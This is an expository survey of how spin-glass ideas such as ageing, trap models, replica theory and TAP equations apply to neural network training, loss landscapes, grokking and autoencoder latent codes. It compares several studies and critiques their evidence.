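*After equilibration* (2026) illustrates the slowdown with Bouchaud's trap model. The system sits in a trap of depth E for a time of about $\tau_0 e^{E/T}$, escapes, and falls into another trap at random. If the depths follow an exponential distribution with mean $T_g$, the share of traps that hold the system for longer than τ is $(\tau_0/\tau)^{T/T_g}$. At $T = T_g/2$, 10% of the traps hold it for more than $100\tau_0$ and 1% for more than $10{,}000\tau_0$. Below $T_g$, the average stay is infinite and the system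 shows what physicists call ageing. The longer it has been running, the deeper its current trap is likely to be and the longer it takes to escape.

Physicists test for ageing by cooling a system suddenly, letting it run for a waiting time $t_w$, and measuring how far it moves in a further time $t$. At equilibrium this distance depends only on $t$, but in an ageing system it also depends on $t_w$, and a system that has waited longer takes longer to move the same distance. According to *Universal activated aging and weak ergodicity breaking in spin and structural glasses* (2025), the dependence on $t_w$ appears only once $t$ is about as long as $t_w$.

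Training resembles sudden cooling, since the weights start random and then move downhill with a little noise. But a network could age without having any bad minima to trap it. The spherical 3-spin glass, the 2015 model for three layers of weights, ages because it runs out of downhill directions and drifts along almost flat ones.

### Four networks and a 3-spin glass

Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, trained four kinds of network on MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs. One had a single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, two were small, and the fourth was ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They had between about 60,000 and tens of millions of weights. Most runs of stochastic gradient descent continued long after the network had classified every training image correctly. The team measured the mean square displacement of the M weights:

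$$\Delta(t_w, t_w+t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[w_i(t_w) - w_i(t_w+t)\right]^2$$

For comparison, they solved the equations of motion of a 3-spin glass after sudden cooling from infinite temperature to T = 0.5, which is below the temperature of about 0.612 where its dynamics become glassy.

The loss barely changed at first, then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. The weights aged during this second stage and stopped ageing when the loss approached zero. From then on, displacements measured at different ages fell on one curve when divided by the strength of the gradient noise, as expected for weights that diffuse across a flat surface. The ResNet18 runs were too short to show this final stage clearly. In deeper networks the curves matched less well, which the team attributed to its approximate correction for the noise.

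| | 3-spin glass | Large networks | Network with 10 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final energy or loss | Above the lowest possible | Close to zero | Above zero |
| Ageing | Continues | Stops when the loss nears zero | Present |
| Displacement over short times | The same at every age, followed by a plateau | Depends on age during the descent, with no plateau | The same at every age |

A glass with as many variables as these networks would take exponentially long to get below its threshold energy. The networks reached the bottom of the loss landscape, so Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that training does not cross large barriers. They attributed the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions. The network with 10,000 hidden neurons supports this because it also aged, even though earlier work suggests that a network with such a wide layer has no barriers. But they inferred the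 flat directions from how the weights moved and from other studies of the Hessian, and did not measure the curvature in these runs.

The 2015 model was therefore right that descent avoids crossing barriers but wrong that it stops above the lowest loss.

The last column of the table comes from another test, in which the team cut the wide layer to 10 neurons and trained the network on CIFAR-10. This network did behave like a glass. The team conjectured a phase transition between an easy phase, in which a network has more than enough weights to fit its data, and a hard phase, in which it has too few. One small network is weak evidence for a phase transition, but later studies have mostly found aging in the same kinds of networks.

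Studies of the loss landscape also support the idea of flat directions. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, report in their review that most Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero and that paths along which the loss does not rise often connect different solutions. They also examined networks that solve differential equations, using a one-dimensional and a two-dimensional problem, and were surprised that the loss appeared smooth and convex near the solutions.

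### A network with a temperature

The noise in stochastic gradient descent changes as the weights move, so it does not correspond to a fixed temperature. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, instead added thermal noise of a chosen temperature to ordinary gradient descent. They used about 10,000 networks with six hidden layers, many of which took over a hundred hours of processor time. The main task was to sort MNIST digits into odd and even, with each image reduced to ten numbers. They repeated much of the analysis on CIFAR-10.

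A network could fit all 60,000 digits once it had about 10,800 weights, or 5.6 images per weight. Gardner's limit for a single neuron is two random patterns per weight. The two cases are not closely comparable, but a higher ratio makes sense for digits because their labels follow a rule.

Kerr Winter and Janssen measured how long a tenth of the weights took to move further than a small fixed distance. In a glass, this time grows enormously as the temperature T falls towards the transition. In the networks it grew only as 1/T, as it would for freely diffusing weights, and in some networks it levelled off at low temperature. The networks also showed no caging, in which neighbouring particles in a glass temporarily trap a particle before it escapes.

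Ageing appeared at low temperature in two groups of networks, those too small to fit the data and those with a penalty on large weights. It never appeared in large networks without the penalty. This is consistent with the 2018 result that large networks age during their descent, because Kerr Winter and Janssen started measuring only after ordinary training had brought the loss close to zero. By that point the 2018 networks had stopped ageing too.

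The results for the penalty are harder to reconcile. Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw no significant difference when they added a penalty, whereas Kerr Winter and Janssen found the strongest ageing in penalised networks. This may be due to the strength of the penalty, which Kerr Winter and Janssen set to a third of the value at which every weight shrinks to zero. Their waiting times $t_w$ spanned less than a factor of ten, which is too little to establish how the ageing depends on $t_w$.

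They found one numerical agreement with the theory of structural glasses, which are made of disordered particles instead of spins. The share of weights that had not moved fell as $t^{-0.48}$, and a simplified version of the theory gives $t^{-0.5}$. I consider this weak evidence, because weights that diffuse independently also give $t^{-0.5}$ at long times.

### Frozen layers

Huang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine*, built a network whose hidden neurons and weights both evolve under a single Hamiltonian, so its landscape combines the energy and loss landscapes. The training images fix the input layer, and their labels fix the output layer. The researchers trained the network on MNIST at a temperature of $10^{-5}$, typically with 2,000 images, and it classified up to about 98% of 400 test images correctly.

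The energy fell logarithmically as the machine aged. In the middle layers, neurons soon lost all resemblance to their earlier states, and the states of separate copies of the machine diverged. The team calls these layers liquid. Layers near the input and output stayed frozen. In one frozen layer, similar weight configurations formed groups within groups, as in Parisi's theory. The same clustering method found no groups in a middle layer, which suggests that it did not simply impose them on the frozen layer, as clustering methods can with almost any data.

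Before the simulations, Hajime Yoshino, a member of the team, had extended Gardner's replica calculation to many layers. It predicts that freezing starts at both ends of the network and that the frozen region deepens with the logarithm of α, here the number of training examples divided by the width of a layer. The simulations agreed with these predictions, even though the calculation assumes random data. However, the detailed measurements used layers of only 10 or 20 neurons and fell in the range that the team calls over-constrained, where one would expect glassy behaviour from the 2018 conjecture.

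### Memorising before generalising

One result fits the conjecture less well. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models, to calculate $(x^2+y)$ modulo 67. It had enough weights to fit its training data perfectly, so the easy phase would seem to describe it.

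The distance the network's weights moved in 20 epochs (passes through the training data) fell about a hundredfold during the first 100 epochs. The team then made several copies of the network from the same state and gave each a different tiny random disturbance. Copies made at the start of training drifted apart, kept the same degree of similarity for a while, and later separated further. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost identical for much longer. Chan and colleagues interpret both findings as signs that the network behaves like a glass.

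The dependence on age is real, but it may arise partly because weights that barely move also barely separate, whatever the shape of the surface around them. The weights also continued to slow down after the network had learned to generalise, so slowness alone does not distinguish memorising from generalising. Earlier work on the same task had found no large-scale barrier in energy or entropy between the two states.

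Chan and colleagues also tried swapping weights, based on a method that speeds up glass simulations by swapping the identities of particles. Whenever the path of the weights became almost straight, they exchanged about 1% of the weights at random within each layer, unless this raised the loss too far. The network generalised much sooner with these swaps. Large random noise had a similar effect, so the speed-up does not depend on anything specific to glasses.

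### Back to neurons as spins

In *Neural Networks as Spin Models*, Barney, Winer and Galitski returned to the energy landscape. They took the weights of a feedforward network at a given moment in training and put an Ising spin in place of every neuron:

$$H(s) = -\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^{(k)}\, s_i^{(k-1)} s_j^{(k)}$$

Here $J^{(k)}$ contains the weights between layers k - 1 and k. Training thus produces a series of magnets, one for each moment.

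Before training, the weights are independent and Gaussian with variance C/N, where N is the number of neurons in the preceding layer and C is a constant. The untrained network is the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick (SK) model with most of its couplings removed, because each spin interacts only with spins in adjacent layers. Mean-field theory still applies because each spin has very many neighbours.

Barney and colleagues used replicas to find where this magnet freezes. They gave each layer its own overlap between copies. After averaging over the weights, the attraction between copies depends on the product of the overlaps in neighbouring layers, so layers help one another to freeze. For L + 1 layers of equal size, the state with no overlaps becomes unstable at

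$$T_c = \sqrt{2C\cos\left(\frac{\pi}{L+2}\right)}$$

With C = 1, the freezing temperature is 1 for two layers and 1.32 for five, and it approaches $\sqrt2$ in a very deep network. A comparison with the SK model explains this limit. A spin in the SK model has squared couplings that add up to 1, and it freezes at T = 1. A spin inside a deep network has two neighbouring layers, so its squared couplings add up to 2C, and it freezes at $T = \sqrt{2C}$. Below the freezing temperature, the copies settle into many different valleys. Older spin-glass theory therefore describes the untrained network, at least once its neurons are replaced by spins.

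### How training removes the glass

Averaging over random weights no longer works after training, because the data have shaped them. The team therefore used the TAP equations for a single set of couplings. Near the transition they take a linear form, as in the Hopfield model:

$$T M_i = \sum_j J_{ij}M_j - \frac{1}{T}\Big(\sum_j J_{ij}^2\Big)M_i$$

The transition is the highest temperature at which this has a nonzero solution for the thermal averages $M_i$.

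In the SK model, one large eigenvalue can change how many solutions appear at the transition. The transition occurs at the temperature T that satisfies T + 1/T = λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the couplings. In a random magnet, λ is 2 and the transition is at T = 1. Many other eigenvalues lie just below 2, so many solutions appear almost together. If one eigenvalue rises to 2.5, the transition moves up to T = 2, where only one solution and its reverse appear.

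Something similar happened during training. Barney and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on MNIST. Some networks used ordinary ReLUs, and others used neurons restricted to +1 and -1 to match the spins. At the higher of two learning rates, the ReLU network misclassified 1.9% of the validation images after 60 epochs, and the binary network misclassified 2.7% after 500.

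In both, a few eigenvalues soon separated from the rest, and the spin-glass transition disappeared. Instead, the spins froze into one arrangement or its reverse. Barney and colleagues call this a hidden order because the arrangement depends on the training data and has no obvious pattern. It resembles the retrieval phase of a Hopfield network with a single pattern. Bachtis and colleagues found similar phase transitions while training Boltzmann machines, and those were also ferromagnetic rather than glassy.

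The transition temperature grew as a power of training time, with a smaller exponent from about the time the validation error stopped improving. With a learning rate 100 times lower, the temperature stayed constant for several epochs before rising, and the leading eigenvalue separated at about the same time.

These results hold only near the transition, where the equations are linear, and more solutions could appear at lower temperatures. The team also kept the SK reaction term throughout, although training makes the couplings correlated. In the Hopfield model, that term gives a freezing temperature that is too high. The error here may be small, because most of the eigenvalues kept their original distribution. Still, the measured temperatures are less certain after training than before.

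### What the magnet shares with the network

The magnet and the trained network have the same weights, and in the binary version their units also take the same two values. But a spin in the magnet responds to the layers on both sides of it, while a neuron in the feedforward network responds only to the layer before it. The network computes its answer from an input image, whereas the magnet's input spins are free to change, so the magnet's hidden order isn't the network's response to any particular digit. The network also has nothing that corresponds to temperature.

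Two networks that compute the same function can correspond to different magnets. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights into a hidden layer by ten and dividing all the weights out of it by ten leaves every output unchanged. But this rescaling changes the magnet's couplings and, in general, its transition temperature.

The rise in transition temperature comes mainly from how the weights are arranged. Larger weights could also raise it, but the smallest value of the reaction term, which depends on the squared weights, changed by at most 1.2%, which mostly rules out this explanation. The spin model is therefore useful for detecting structure in weights, but it does not explain why gradient descent finds that structure. The transition temperature also kept rising after the error had levelled off, so it does not directly measure how well the network performs.

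### Latent variables as spins

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure*, studied autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and then reconstruct the image from it. They treat the latent numbers as the spins and state explicitly that the weights are not spins. For a given image, the energy of a code is the reconstruction error plus a penalty that favours certain codes. The weights of the decoder, the part that reconstructs the image, are the fixed disorder. This is closer to an energy landscape than to a loss landscape, although the spins take continuous values.

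They proved that this energy can be written as a sum of interactions among one, two, three or more spins, and that the interactions weaken quickly as they involve more spins. The theorem assumes that the higher derivatives of the reconstruction error are small enough, but not that the couplings are independent or Gaussian. Many smooth functions with a single valley would also satisfy this assumption, so the theorem doesn't show that an autoencoder is a spin glass.

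The main measurement was the overlap between the codes of two different images. In a standard autoencoder, most overlaps were close to zero, which the team calls the disordered phase. A penalty that acts like a magnetic field pushed the codes together. The overlaps varied most at an intermediate penalty strength, and the codes were most useful near that point. In one MNIST example, averaging 128 latent numbers down to three revealed clusters of digits only in the ordered phase. But a simple classifier that used all 128 exceeded 90% accuracy in both phases, so the disordered codes still contained information about the digits.

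Ascárate and colleagues connect this to practical gains from their earlier work. Compressing the codes improved the detection of unusual images. On a standard score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection rose from about 0.66 to 0.76 for Mars rover photographs and from 0.74 to 0.79 for galaxies. On CIFAR-10, compression improved both generated images and reconstructions. Too much compression made the reconstructions worse.

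The evidence for a glass is weaker than the evidence that compression helps. With intermediate compression, the distances between codes formed a single peak for ordinary galaxies and many peaks for unusual ones, and the team interprets the many peaks as replica symmetry breaking. But in spin-glass theory the overlap compares two states of the same system under the same energy function, whereas here each image has its own energy function. The many peaks could simply mean that there are several kinds of unusual galaxy.
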